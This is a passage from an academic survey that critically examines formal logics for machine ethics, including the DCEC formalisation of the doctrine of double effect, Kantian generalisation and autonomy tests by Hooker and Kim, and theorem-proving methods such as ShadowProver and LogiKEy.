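| 5 | I(r, now, χ) | From lines 2 to 4, by DCEC's rule for obligations |

The obligation in line 2 is a premise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer to derive it from more basic ones, but they point out that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the people on the track.

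F3a needs one more step, because it concerns effects at particular moments. In a file of test inputs on Govindarajulu's GitHub account, naveensundarg, the prover must show that the agent intends P₁ not to be dead at moment 5 and P₂ not to be dead at moment 6. None of the rules printed for DCEC lets the prover derive these narrower intentions from line 5. It needs an additional rule under which agents intend at least the simple logical consequences of what they intend.

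This rule must not use the agent's beliefs about what saving the pair will cause. If it did, the agent would count as intending any resulting death, as under a possible-worlds account of intention, and would fail F3b even if the death was a side effect.

### Switching and pushing

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two versions of the trolley problem. The trolley moves one position per moment along the main track, where P₁ is at position 4 and P₂ at position 5. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 onto a side track, where it will kill P₃. In the other, the agent can push P₃ onto the main track at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills P₃. A death has a utility of −1, every other fluent has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

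| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | Holds | Fails |

Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, took another 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both versions together. Checking F4 took less time when it failed than when it held, probably because one harm used as a means is enough to violate it.

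Only F4 distinguishes the two actions. The number of deaths is the same, and the agent's intention comes from the same obligation. In both cases the agent intends only to save P₁ and P₂, and no intention to kill P₃ follows from Γ, so the push does not violate F3b. Many philosophers would disagree with this result, because they would say that someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley intends to harm him as a means.

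The pushing example also leaves the agent with an obligation that it is not permitted to fulfil. Under Γ, the agent ought to save the pair, but the only way to do so is to push P₃, which the doctrine forbids. The doctrine determines whether an action is permissible, but it does not cover what the agent should do when only an impermissible action would fulfil an obligation.

### Checking the printed formulas

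The reported results fit the doctrine, but several of the formulas do not produce them as written. In the arXiv version, F1 reads:

Γ ⊬ ¬O(r, t, σ, ¬happens(action(r, α), t))

An action is forbidden if the agent ought not to do it, which is written O(…, ¬happens(…)). The printed formula therefore requires that Γ not prove that the action is *not* forbidden. If Γ is consistent, every action that it proves forbidden passes, and every action that it proves not forbidden fails.

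There are two ways to correct this. Deleting the ¬ in front of O lets an action pass unless one can prove that it is forbidden. Changing ⊬ to ⊢ gives a stricter condition, which requires a proof that the action is not forbidden. An action that Γ does not mention would pass the first condition but fail the second. Both the arXiv and IJCAI conference versions list ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) among the statements that a verifier must be able to obtain about a system, which supports the stricter condition.

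The definition of "means" has a similar problem. The idea is to remove the people and things involved in a harm and see whether the good effect still occurs. The notation ⊙(f) stands for all the names and function terms in fluent f, so ⊙(dead(P₃)) contains just P₃. The notation ⊗(Γ, θ) stands for the formulas in Γ that contain no term from the set θ. The remaining premises are therefore ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)), and f is a means to a later effect g if g follows from Γ but these premises imply that g does not occur. But the printed test is:

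Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

The subtraction reverses the selection, so that only the formulas that *do* mention P₃ remain.

The good effect of pushing is that P₁ survives. The definition in the prose removes every formula that mentions P₃, including the one for the push. The trolley then continues to position 4 and kills P₁, so P₃'s death counts as a means. For switching, the trolley still turns onto the side track and P₁ still survives, so P₃'s death is a side effect. Both classifications match the reported results. The printed formula instead removes the axioms about the trolley, because they do not mention P₃. Nothing then implies that P₁ dies, so pushing would pass F4 too.

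The conference version also has the extra Γ that the subtraction requires. The GitHub test file does not cover F1, F2 or the definition of "means". Since the reported results match the prose, the mistake is probably in the notation rather than in the program that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran.

A smaller problem is that the definition joins its parts with "if … then", so a harm that never occurs would count as a means to any later effect. This causes no errors in F4, which considers only effects that occur.

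### Does F2 count the lives saved?

F2 adds up the utilities of the fluents that the action makes true (α_I) and subtracts those of the fluents it makes false (α_T), for every moment after the action up to H:

Γ ⊢ Σ_{y=t+1}^{H} ( Σ_{f∈α_I} μ(f, y) − Σ_{f∈α_T} μ(f, y) ) > γ

Switching makes dead(P₃) true, which contributes −1 at each moment. It does not make dead(P₁) or dead(P₂) false, because P₁ and P₂ are alive and those fluents are already false. The total is −(H − t), so switching fails F2, and so does pushing. With this utility function, an action could get a positive total only by making dead(P) false for someone who is already dead.

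The sum includes the lives saved only if α_T includes fluents that the action prevents from becoming true. The sum for each moment is then −1 − (−1 − 1) = 1, which exceeds 0.5. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably did something equivalent, since they computed F2 from simulations of each version with and without the action. F3a needs the same change, because no fluent in the examples has a positive utility and the only possible good effect is to prevent a death.

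Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a later H gives a stronger version of the doctrine. This is true of F3b and F4, which must then hold over more moments, but F2 can become easier to satisfy because its threshold stays the same while the benefits accumulate. For example, an action with a net gain of 0.01 per moment fails F2 over ten moments, when the total is 0.1, but passes over a hundred, when the total is 1.

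F2 and F4 contain no belief operator, so they reflect the agent's beliefs only if Γ consists of what the agent believes about the world. If Γ instead describes the actual tracks, an agent that switches the trolley because it wrongly believes the side track is empty gets the same result on these conditions as an agent that can see P₃.

### Means, side effects and the people involved

Even without the subtraction, the definition of "means" has problems. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when two effects involve the same object, which happens often in medicine. Suppose a drug makes a patient's hair fall out in the second week and cures her cancer by the third month. The definition tests whether the hair loss is a means to the cure by removing every formula that mentions the patient. Without those formulas there is no treatment and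 no cure, so the hair loss counts as a means, and F4 forbids the drug.

The definition also gives the wrong result when there are more causes than necessary. Suppose a trolley is heading toward five people, and a lever opens a trapdoor above the track. If one man is standing on the trapdoor and his body would stop the trolley, F4 forbids pulling the lever. If two men are standing on it and either body would be enough, the trolley still stops when the formulas about one of them are removed. Neither death then counts as a means, so the agent may pull the lever even though this kills two people instead of one.

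However, the definition offers an answer to a well-known objection called the problem of closeness. Someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley could claim to be using only his body, since the plan would work just as well if he survived. The formal test removes the man, not just his death, so this excuse fails. Warren Quinn proposed a similar revision of the doctrine, which singles out harm that comes to people because the agent deliberately involves them in a plan.

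But the formal test then forbids a soldier from throwing himself on a grenade to protect others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is a standard example of what the doctrine permits, even though the soldier deliberately involves himself in the plan. The test forbids it because his comrades would die if one removed him from the premises. Quinn holds only that harm of this kind needs a larger benefit to justify it, whereas a single violation of F4 rules out the action however many people it saves.

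### Would the agent rather not face the choice?

F5 is about what the agent would do in other circumstances. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2018) splits it into two parts. The agent must desire to be in a different situation in which it could take an action that is not forbidden and has no bad effects. It must also believe that, in such a situation, it would not perform the action in question.

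The formula φ ↪ ψ means "if φ were true, ψ would be true". If φ is consistent, one can prove φ ↪ ψ from a set of premises Γ exactly when one can prove ψ from φ together with some subset Γ′ of Γ that is consistent with φ. In other words, one discards premises that conflict with φ and sees what follows from φ and the rest. When the conditional is inside a belief, the subset must come from the agent's beliefs.

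One test problem has two premises, that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. Keeping only the first premise, one can prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human. But the definition also allows one to keep only the second, which proves that he *would* be human. Opposite conclusions can both be provable because the definition does not specify which premises to give up first.

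This makes a proof of F5 weak evidence of reluctance. Suppose the agent believes it is about to throw the switch. If we keep that belief and discard the ones that conflict with it, we can prove that the agent believes it would throw the switch even if it had a harmless option. A verifier should at least check that this opposite conclusion is not provable, which again requires showing that no proof exists.

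Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proved the desire in about 0.78 seconds and the belief in about 8.4 seconds. Their premises include common knowledge that agents should not perform forbidden actions and that, outside a dilemma, they will choose an action with only good effects. In effect, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that every agent is reluctant to cause harm. The proof therefore does not identify agents that would welcome the chance to cause harm, unless someone replaces this assumption with information about the agent in question.

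On 16 general test problems with 2 to 15 premises each, the prover averaged 2.5 seconds to prove a counterfactual that holds. It averaged 19.7 seconds on absurd counterfactuals, mainly because the searches ran out of time. The prover cannot always decide whether a set of premises is consistent, so it treats the set as consistent if it finds no contradiction within a time limit.

### The loop track and triple effect

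In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya use six trolley cases from John Mikhail's research. In each, five people are in danger and the agent can save them through an action that kills one man.

| Case | What saves the five | Most people's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley turns onto a side track, where the man is | Permissible |
| Footbridge | The agent pushes the man into the trolley's path | Impermissible |
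| Loop track | The side track leads back to the five, but the man's body slows the trolley | Impermissible |
| Man in front | A heavy object on the side track slows the trolley, and the man is in front of it | Permissible |
| Drop man | A switch drops the man into the trolley's path | Impermissible |
| Collapse bridge | A switch drops a footbridge into the trolley's path, with the man on it | Permissible |

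F4 gives the majority verdict in all six cases with the prose definition of "means". Without the man, the heavy object and the footbridge would still stop the trolley, but on the loop track the trolley would come back and kill the five.

The loop track is controversial, however. Michael Otsuka reports that most moral philosophers think turning the trolley there is permissible. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is meant to explain why, by distinguishing acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. Turning the trolley removes the original threat to the five but creates a new one, since the trolley will come round the loop. The agent turns it because it will hit the man, which removes the new threat, but need not turn it in order to hit him. If the loop were empty and the agent also pushed a man onto it, the agent would be acting in order to have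 the trolley hit him, which Kamm's doctrine forbids.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through the condition on means. It does in the sense that their conditions are stricter, so any action that passes them also avoids intended harm. But the condition on means forbids turning the trolley onto the loop, which triple effect should permit. To permit it, they would have to drop F4 and rely on F3b to exclude intended harm. Pushing P₃ would then be permissible too, since it failed only F4. To capture Kamm's distinction, the logic would need a way to derive that someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley intends the trolley to hit him.

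### Rival formalisations in logic programming

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a logic program that generates the possible decisions and their consequences. A constraint eliminates decisions that involve an intentional killing, and a preference rule then selects the remaining decision with the best consequences. The program reproduces the verdicts of double effect, as well as the verdict of triple effect in the loop track case, where the two doctrines disagree.

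In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) object that the programmer has already done the moral reasoning. In the footbridge program, one rule classifies the death of a human who stops the train as an intentional killing. The program starts with the classification it should derive, and each new case needs a new program. This objection is convincing if the aim is to verify a moral decision, because a proof that an act is wrong adds little when a premise already classifies it as an intentional killing.

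Berreby and colleagues instead describe the world without moral labels and add the ethical rules separately. Their description, in a version of the event calculus, includes both the switch and the footbridge. An event is undesirable if it violates a right, such as the right to stay alive. One of their rules for means is:

Impermissible(A) ← A causes E₁, E₁ prevents E₂, and both E₁ and E₂ are undesirable

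Pushing the man causes a collision with him, which prevents the collision with the five, so pushing is impermissible. Throwing the switch prevents the collision with the five without using the death on the side track as a means. When the program must choose between the two actions, it selects throwing the switch.

This approach has a clear advantage over F2 because it defines prevention explicitly. One event prevents a second if it removes a condition the second requires, all the other required conditions are met, and the second does not occur. The program can therefore count saving the five as an effect of the switch.

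Berreby and colleagues also argue against defining causes by asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw one if she doesn't. Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. Their program follows the chain of events that actually occurred, so it identifies Suzy as the cause. The same argument applies to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition of "means", which is why it fails for the two men on the trapdoor.

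The rule for weighing good against bad is also flawed because it compares events in pairs, forbidding an action if one bad event involves more people than one good event. An action that killed three people in three separate accidents to save a group of two would pass, because no single accident involves more than two people.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord criticise both logic programs for lacking operators for knowledge, belief and intention. They argue that systems without these operators can quickly produce contradictions like the one about the owner of the knife. That contradiction does not arise in the trolley program of Berreby and colleagues because the program makes no statements about what anyone knows. Its more serious limitation is that it cannot represent differences between agents' minds. Berreby and colleagues treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it, so the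 car that likes killing dogs would get the same verdict as the car that does not.

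## Testing whether an agent's reasons could be shared by everyone

The doctrine of double effect judges an action by what the agent intends and by how the harm comes about. Immanuel Kant's ethics considers whether everyone who has the agent's reasons could act on them. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim turn this idea into a test for the rules in a machine's program.

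Hooker and Kim start from the claim that if certain reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for every agent to whom they apply. An agent who acts on a reason is therefore committed to everyone acting on it, and the reasoning is incoherent if the reason would disappear once everyone did. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent here, not the machine.

### Action plans and rational belief

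An action plan has the form C(a) ⇒ A(a), where C(a) is the list of agent a's reasons and A(a) is the action. The arrow ⇒ means that the agent takes these reasons to be sufficient for the action. It differs from the → of first-order logic, because C(a) → A(a) is true whenever C(a) is false, whatever the agent thinks. Each reason on the list must also be necessary, so that the agent might not act without it.

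Hooker and Kim then define three operators:

- **□S** means that the agent is rationally constrained to believe S, so that denying S would be irrational.
- **◇S** is short for ¬□¬S, and they read it as "the agent can rationally believe S".
- **P(S)** means that S is physically possible.

The belief operator B describes what an agent actually believes. A foolish thief might believe that shops would never react to mass theft, and he would then pass a test that used B. The operators □ and ◇ concern what it is rational for him to believe, so his foolishness doesn't help him. The drawback is that a verifier can look up a robot's beliefs in its stored information but cannot look up what rationality requires. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) also states that it only borrows the notation for these operators and defines no deductive system or formal semantics for them,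 so a theorem prover would need rules that the paper does not supply.

The definition of ◇ is also weaker than its reading as "can rationally be believed". Suppose a coin has landed out of sight. Rationality doesn't require anyone to deny that it landed heads, which is enough to make ◇heads true by definition. But nobody can rationally believe that it landed heads, since the evidence supports suspending judgement. An agent with no idea what would happen if everyone acted alike could therefore pass a test that uses ◇.

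### Stealing a watch

A customer in a department store sees watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras nearby, and steals one. The plan has two reasons:

- C₁(a): a would like a new watch.
- C₂(a): a can get away with stealing one.
- A(a): a will steal a watch.

According to the generalisation principle, an action plan is ethical only if this formula is true:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

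The agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons could hold, and that it could act on them, while everyone else had the same plan. For the thief, C(a) is C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a), and the check goes like this:

1. Suppose everyone has the thief's plan.
2. Many customers would like a watch and could take one unnoticed, so they steal.
3. The shop puts the watches under glass and installs a security system.
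4. The thief can no longer get away with it, so C₂(a) is false.
5. The formula requires C₂(a) to be true, and the thief is rationally constrained to believe that this combination is impossible.

The plan fails the test because mass theft would remove one of the thief's own reasons for stealing. The result does not depend on whether mass theft would be bad.

This explains why the test does not condemn every lie. Someone who lies because deceiving people is convenient needs them to believe the lie, and they wouldn't if everyone lied for that reason. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, contrast this liar with the people who told the Nazi police they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding, in order to avoid giving the family away. If everyone with that reason lied, the police might stop believing the answer, but they still wouldn't learn where the family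 was.

### The ambulance driver

An ambulance driver with no patient on board is late for an appointment with his boss, and uses the siren and lights to get through heavy traffic. The verdict depends on how one describes his reasons:

| | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Why time matters | He is late for an appointment with his boss | It is really important to be on time |
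| Why he needs the siren | Heavy traffic will make him late without it | He will be late without it |
| Risk | He can get away with it | He can get away with it |
| If every driver had this plan | The situation is rare, so he could still get away with it | The city would monitor drivers and crack down |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Hooker and Kim rule out the narrow description by requiring action plans to be as general as the agent's reasoning. Formally, if C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan. One can find the right level of generality by varying the case. For example, the driver might be late to collect his children from day care because the engine wouldn't start. If he would use the siren then too, the boss and the traffic were not his real reasons.

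The same problem can arise in software. In their 2019 article, Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance with a separate instruction for each pair of locations and each time of day, such as using the siren for non-emergency trips from X to Y between 9 and 10 am if it saves time. Testing the program line by line would find no fault, because each instruction applies too rarely to change how other drivers behave. But the designer's actual reason, to save time on all such trips, fails the test because other drivers would learn to ignore ambulances.

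### Joint autonomy and the refused medicine

Under a second principle, agents must not interfere with each other's action plans. Let b₁ to bₙ be other agents with plans C₁(b₁) ⇒ A₁(b₁) and so on. Agent a's plan violates their joint autonomy if:

□P(C(a) ∧ C₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(bₙ)) ∧ □(A(a) blocks (A₁(b₁) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ(bₙ)))

In other words, a must believe that everyone's reasons could hold at once, and that a's action would then prevent at least one of the others from carrying out their plans. Hooker and Kim do not analyse "blocks" further. The word "joint" covers cases like throwing a bomb into a crowd, where the bomber knows that the bomb will end somebody's plans but may not know whose. A principle about each person separately would miss such cases, much as the railway robot's second principle missed the unidentified person on the track.

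Hooker and Kim apply the principle to a case from Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. A system reminds a patient to take a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and she refuses. Following two biomedical ethicists, Anderson and Anderson assume that the system should not notify its overseer. They score each option for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, which gives (0, 1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, 2) for not notifying.

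Hooker and Kim object that scoring lets benefits to many people outweigh one person's autonomy. If a company could benefit 10,000 stockholders by sending an innocent manager to prison, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it, although −2 would be enough if there were only one stockholder. They also deny that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy. She may prefer secrecy, but a preference is not an action plan, and notification does not stop her from doing anything.

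They then change the case so that patients who refuse medicine lose certain privileges. The proposed policy is to notify only if the patient has given informed consent:

Consented(b) ∧ ¬Takes(b) ⇒ Notify(a, b)

A patient who wants to use the privileges could have either of two plans. The table compares them with this policy and with a policy of always notifying.

| Patient's reasons for using the privileges | Notify only with consent | Always notify |
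|---|---|---|
| Takes(b) ∧ Wants(b) | No conflict: she cannot both take and refuse the medicine | No conflict, for the same reason |
| ¬Consented(b) ∧ ¬Takes(b) ∧ Wants(b) | No conflict: she cannot both have consented and not have consented | Violation: all the reasons can hold at once |

The policy with consent therefore respects autonomy, but the other does not if any patient has the second plan. Hooker and Kim add that staff must make sure the patient understands the policy, and that she must have realistic alternatives to consenting.

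The table leaves out a patient who consented on arrival, refuses the medicine today and plans to use the privileges anyway. Hooker and Kim exclude this plan as irrational, because once a patient consents, any later plan to use the privileges after a refusal must include the condition that she has not consented. But a patient can withdraw her consent, and the formula cannot represent this because Consented(b) has no time argument.

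### Test propositions

For each action plan, Kim and colleagues use logic to derive from these principles a "test proposition", which must be true if the plan is ethical. They then use empirical methods, including machine learning, to judge whether it is true. For the watch theft, one could ask shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. Kim and colleagues consider it essential not to derive the moral principles from observation, because people often behave badly. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to produce racist messages.

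One of their examples concerns a driver, a. A pedestrian, b, dashes in front of a's car while another driver, c, follows close behind. If a brakes hard, c may crash into a's car. If a doesn't brake, the car will certainly kill or seriously injure b. Kim and colleagues use a simpler condition for autonomy here, under which a's plan is consistent with b's if:

◇P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

Either *a* can rationally believe that both actions are possible together, or *a* need not believe that both sets of reasons can hold together. Both *b* and *c* have plans that a serious injury would ruin, such as going to work.

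| | Braking and c's plan | Not braking and b's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rationally believe that both actions are possible together? | Yes, because c might avoid a crash | No, because the car will hit b |
| Is a free to doubt that the reasons can hold together? | Irrelevant, since one "yes" is enough | No, because they plainly can |
| Test proposition | True | False |

Not braking violates b's autonomy, so a should brake. An earlier version of the paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), adds that there is little point in surveying drivers about this case, because physics determines the answer.

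The verdict is sensible, but the reasoning uses a different standard of possibility from the one in the theft case. Braking passes because c might avoid a crash, "even if this is improbable". By that standard the watch thief should pass too, since it is physically possible for shops to leave their watches unlocked. If P instead means "reasonably likely", the thief fails as intended, but so does braking whenever a crash is likely, which would leave the driver with no permissible option. The notation does not show which meaning P has, so a verifier would have to choose one before judging any test proposition.

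The third principle concerns utility, meaning whatever the agent regards as valuable in itself, such as happiness:

◇∀X(Allowed(X) → utility(A) ≥ utility(X))

Here utility(X) is the total expected utility, for everyone affected, of doing X when the agent's reasons hold. Allowed(X) restricts the comparison to available actions that pass the other two tests. The agent must be able to rationally believe that no such alternative has a higher expected utility. Unlike the belief version of utilitarianism, which permitted the mine rescuer no action, this principle lets her leave both shafts open, the action with the highest expected utility.

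Local customs can affect the result. In some places, drivers pull out of side streets without waiting for a gap, and the traffic makes room for them. Elsewhere, drivers don't expect this and it could cause an accident, so waiting has the higher expected utility. A survey of drivers can therefore help settle the test proposition for a self-driving car.

Because X ranges over predicates, the formula belongs to second-order logic, which has no complete proof system under the standard semantics. A designer could avoid this by naming actions, as in give(penicillin, p), and quantifying over them. A harder problem is that the principles refer to each other. The utility principle compares a plan only with alternatives that respect autonomy, and Kim and colleagues hold that interfering with a plan does not violate autonomy if the plan fails the utility principle. They say that the definition applies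 recursively but do not show that the recursion always ends.

### Who decides what the reasons were?

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives a standard example of a plan tailored to pass the test: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." The plan passes because so few people have this name that their lies would not destroy trust. Singh's system cannot tell which circumstances are morally relevant, a limitation that Singh acknowledges.

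Hooker and Kim's rule about generality is a good reply if John Doe would lie under any name. It works less well if an agent's reasons really are narrow. An ambulance driver who would misuse the siren only for his boss really does have a narrow plan, so he passes the test. For software, it may be unclear whose reasons count. Ten engineers may have written the siren rule for different reasons, or nobody may have written it. Hooker and Kim conclude that if an ambulance follows a neural network's output, the designer must investigate what would happen if all ambulances followed that network. They concede that this could be difficult because the network is not transparent.

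In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) defines a plan as only an action and a purpose, so that an agent can't tailor the circumstances to pass the test. But the agent can still tailor the description of the action. Olson admits that a murder might pass if described as destroying a collection of cells, and that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement.

The autonomy principle is just as sensitive to descriptions. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that it forbids taking the last slice of brie at a party if another guest also plans to take it. One could reply that each guest plans to take the slice only if nobody else takes it first. The two sets of reasons then exclude each other, as in the medication case, so the principle is not violated. But by the same reasoning, a mugger could claim that he did not violate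 the principle because his victim planned to walk home only if nobody stopped her. The principle needs some limit on which conditions can be read into other people's plans. Hooker and Kim's requirements for genuine consent provide only part of that limit.

McDonald also discusses Thomas Powers's argument that Kantian rules have exceptions and so require non-monotonic logic, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. But ordinary logic is enough if an action plan includes its exceptions among the reasons C(x). This handles the exceptions that the programmer has thought of, and somebody has to revise the plan to cover any others.

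### Plans that pass but seem wrong

McDonald describes a society in which everyone agrees that self-driving cars may swerve into a small group of pedestrians to save a larger number of passengers. Everyone could share this plan and has consented to it, and it saves the most lives, but McDonald considers it wrong because it treats the pedestrians merely as a means. Hooker and Kim could question the consent if people had no realistic way to refuse. More importantly, Kim and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that the three principles may not be sufficient, so although failing any test shows that a plan is unethical, passing all three does not prove that it is permissible. The braking verdict therefore also assumes that at least one of the driver's options is permissible.

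Another of McDonald's examples is a plan never to help anyone. A world in which nobody helps is grim but possible, so the plan passes the generalisation test. Kant still condemned it, because he thought nobody could rationally *will* such a world. The plan would often violate Hooker and Kim's utility principle, but that principle requires the best available action every time, which McDonald finds too demanding.

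Olson derives a more modest duty to help someone. Everyone wants leisure, and nobody can stay alive without help from another person. An agent who wills that everyone refuse to help for the sake of leisure therefore wills a world in which she is dead. Her will contradicts itself because she has to be alive to will anything. The proof works only because the formulas leave out times. Olson supports the premise about help partly by pointing out that infants need care, but an adult who has already received that care could will that people stop helping from now on. The proof would need an added premise that she will need help again.

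### Predicting what everyone would do

McDonald argued in 2022 that existing AI could not apply the generalisation test, because a machine would have to imagine a world in which everyone shared the plan and judge what was rational to believe about it. That argument is now dated, since current language models can discuss such worlds in detail. Hooker and Kim's 2018 proposal did not require a machine to do this, because the programmer applies the tests. Hooker and Kim claim to need human judgement "only in matters of fact".

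These facts can be difficult to establish. Surveys of shop owners are some evidence about mass theft, but people are not always good at predicting how they would react to situations they have never faced. In *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, Hooker compares applying ethical principles to applying Maxwell's equations in physics, and says that nobody should expect it to be easy. That is a fair reply to people who want simple answers, but nobody can test predictions about universal theft by experiment, the way physicists test theirs.

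Olson's work shows that the exact wording of a prediction can matter a great deal. In one example, Karli considers falsely promising Jan that she will repay a loan, so that she can get money for travel. Olson assumes that somebody else also wants travel money, that a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, Karli's promise would not get her the money. But by acting on her plan, she treats the promise as a way to get it, and this contradiction makes the plan impermissible.

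The last premise is far too strong. If we add to Γ that one person makes a false promise, it follows that nobody believes any promise and that no promise brings in money. The same steps would then make it impermissible for Karli to make Jan an *honest* promise. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that "all" and "some" cannot express this, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

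Singh uses a weaker premise, that nobody believes a statement if *everyone* lies about it. This premise doesn't imply that a single liar stops people from believing the statement, and Singh can still use it to prove that lying is wrong when the liar's plan depends on someone believing the lie. But it doesn't cover a world in which only nine people in ten lie.

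## Finding and checking the proofs by machine

A person can check the six-line care-robot proof by hand. The trolley examples had almost forty premises each, and a working hospital robot would need far more, so a program has to search for the proof. First-order logic has good programs for this. Many add the negation of the goal to the premises and try to derive a contradiction with a rule called resolution, which infers "Q or S" from "P or Q" and "not P or S". If the formulas contain variables, the prover first looks for values that make the two occurrences of P match, a step called unification.

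These first-order provers have no rules for the belief operator, so designers have to express belief in a form the provers can use.

### Three ways to use a first-order prover

Govindarajulu and colleagues compare three approaches. The simplest and fastest is to declare B an ordinary predicate and hand everything to the prover, but this allows the substitution that produced the contradiction about the owner of the knife.

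A designer can instead encode the whole proof theory in first-order logic. Each formula of the original logic becomes a term, like the name of an object, and the premises describe which formulas one can derive from which others. Modus ponens, for example, becomes:

∀x∀y (Derivable(if(x, y)) ∧ Derivable(x) → Derivable(y))

This is accurate but can be slow. The prover has efficient built-in methods for "if" and "for all", but it can't apply them to formulas it handles only as names, so it has to work through every small step of the encoded logic.

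The group's own program, ShadowProver, alternates between first-order proof and rules for the modal operators, an approach called shadowing. Before each call to SNARK, a first-order prover, ShadowProver replaces every formula that begins with a modal operator by an atom, a statement with no internal structure. SNARK receives only the atom, so it can't substitute anything inside a belief.

Suppose the robot is considering the action g = give(penicillin, p), and Γ contains the moral principle for this one action, B Harms(g, p) → ¬Permitted(r, g). The proof then goes like this:

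| Step | Formulas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace beliefs with atoms | B Allergic(p, penicillin) | Q₁ |
| | B ∀x∀d (Allergic(x, d) → Harms(give(d, x), x)) | Q₂ |
| | B Harms(g, p) → ¬Permitted(r, g) | Q₃ → ¬Permitted(r, g) |
| Try to prove ¬Permitted(r, g) | Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ → ¬Permitted(r, g) | Fails, because nothing yields Q₃ |
| Reason inside the robot's beliefs | Allergic(p, penicillin), ∀x∀d (Allergic(x, d) → Harms(give(d, x), x)) | Harms(g, p) |
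| Restore the operator | B Harms(g, p) joins the premises | Its atom is Q₃ |
| Try again | Q₃, Q₃ → ¬Permitted(r, g) | ¬Permitted(r, g) |

The second attempt succeeds because the same formula always gets the same atom. In the knife example, "a knows that the owner is the killer" and "a knows that Moe is the killer" are different formulas and get different atoms, so the fact that Moe is the owner has no effect on them.

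The trace used the principle for a single action because the published algorithm has no rule for variables that a quantifier outside the operator binds. Line 5 of the original proof contains B Harms(a, x), and an atom has no place for a and x. If one follows the instructions literally, the result can even be unsound. Suppose there is someone whom the robot believes to be on the track, and the robot must warn anyone whom it believes to be there:

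- ∃x B OnTrack(x) becomes ∃x Q.
- ∀x (B OnTrack(x) → MustWarn(x)) becomes ∀x (Q → MustWarn(x)).

It now follows that the robot must warn everybody in the world. The atom could keep its variables, as in Q(x), but the prover would then need a rule for which names may replace x, and this depends on which names are rigid.

Govindarajulu and colleagues leave proofs of soundness and completeness to future work. Their algorithm also assumes that the first-order prover reports failure whenever no proof exists, which no prover can always do because first-order logic is undecidable. In practice the prover needs a time limit, so it misses any proof that takes longer to find. ShadowProver was still quick enough for the trolley examples.

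### Defining belief in higher-order logic

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that avoids switching between two kinds of reasoning. LogiKEy uses higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for properties and functions as well as objects, so the modal operators can be defined inside the logic.

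The definitions treat a formula as a function that takes a world and returns "true" or "false". The notation λw.(…) stands for the function that takes w and returns whatever is in the brackets. With R w v for "at w, the agent considers v possible", belief and "for all" become:

B := λφ. λw. ∀v (R w v → φ v)

∀ := λP. λw. ∀x (P x w)

The first line is the possible-worlds account of belief, written as a definition that a prover can unfold. LogiKEy writes the operator as a box or a diamond and mostly uses it for obligation, but the definition is the same. The second line assumes fixed domains. For varying domains, the designer adds a condition that x exists at w.

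Line 5 of the care-robot proof causes no trouble here. At world w it unfolds to:

∀a∀x (∀v (R w v → Harms a x v) → ¬Permitted r a w)

Because a and x are ordinary variables, the prover can replace them with g and p. Closure and necessitation follow from the definition of B, and the designer gets the other axioms by adding conditions on R. For example, ∀w∃v R w v yields the consistency axiom.

Benzmüller and colleagues separate the work into three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory, and the application. If an application gives a strange verdict, the designer can change the theory or the logic and run the same provers again. This approach requires a logic whose semantics the designer can write as definitions. DCEC explicitly has no possible-worlds semantics, so a designer would have to give it one first.

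### Searching for counterexamples

LogiKEy runs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which includes two model finders, Nitpick and Nunchaku. A model finder searches for a set of worlds and facts that makes the given formulas true. If it finds a model of Γ, Γ is consistent. If it finds a model in which Γ is true and the proposed verdict is false, the verdict does not follow from Γ, and the designer can inspect the model to see why.

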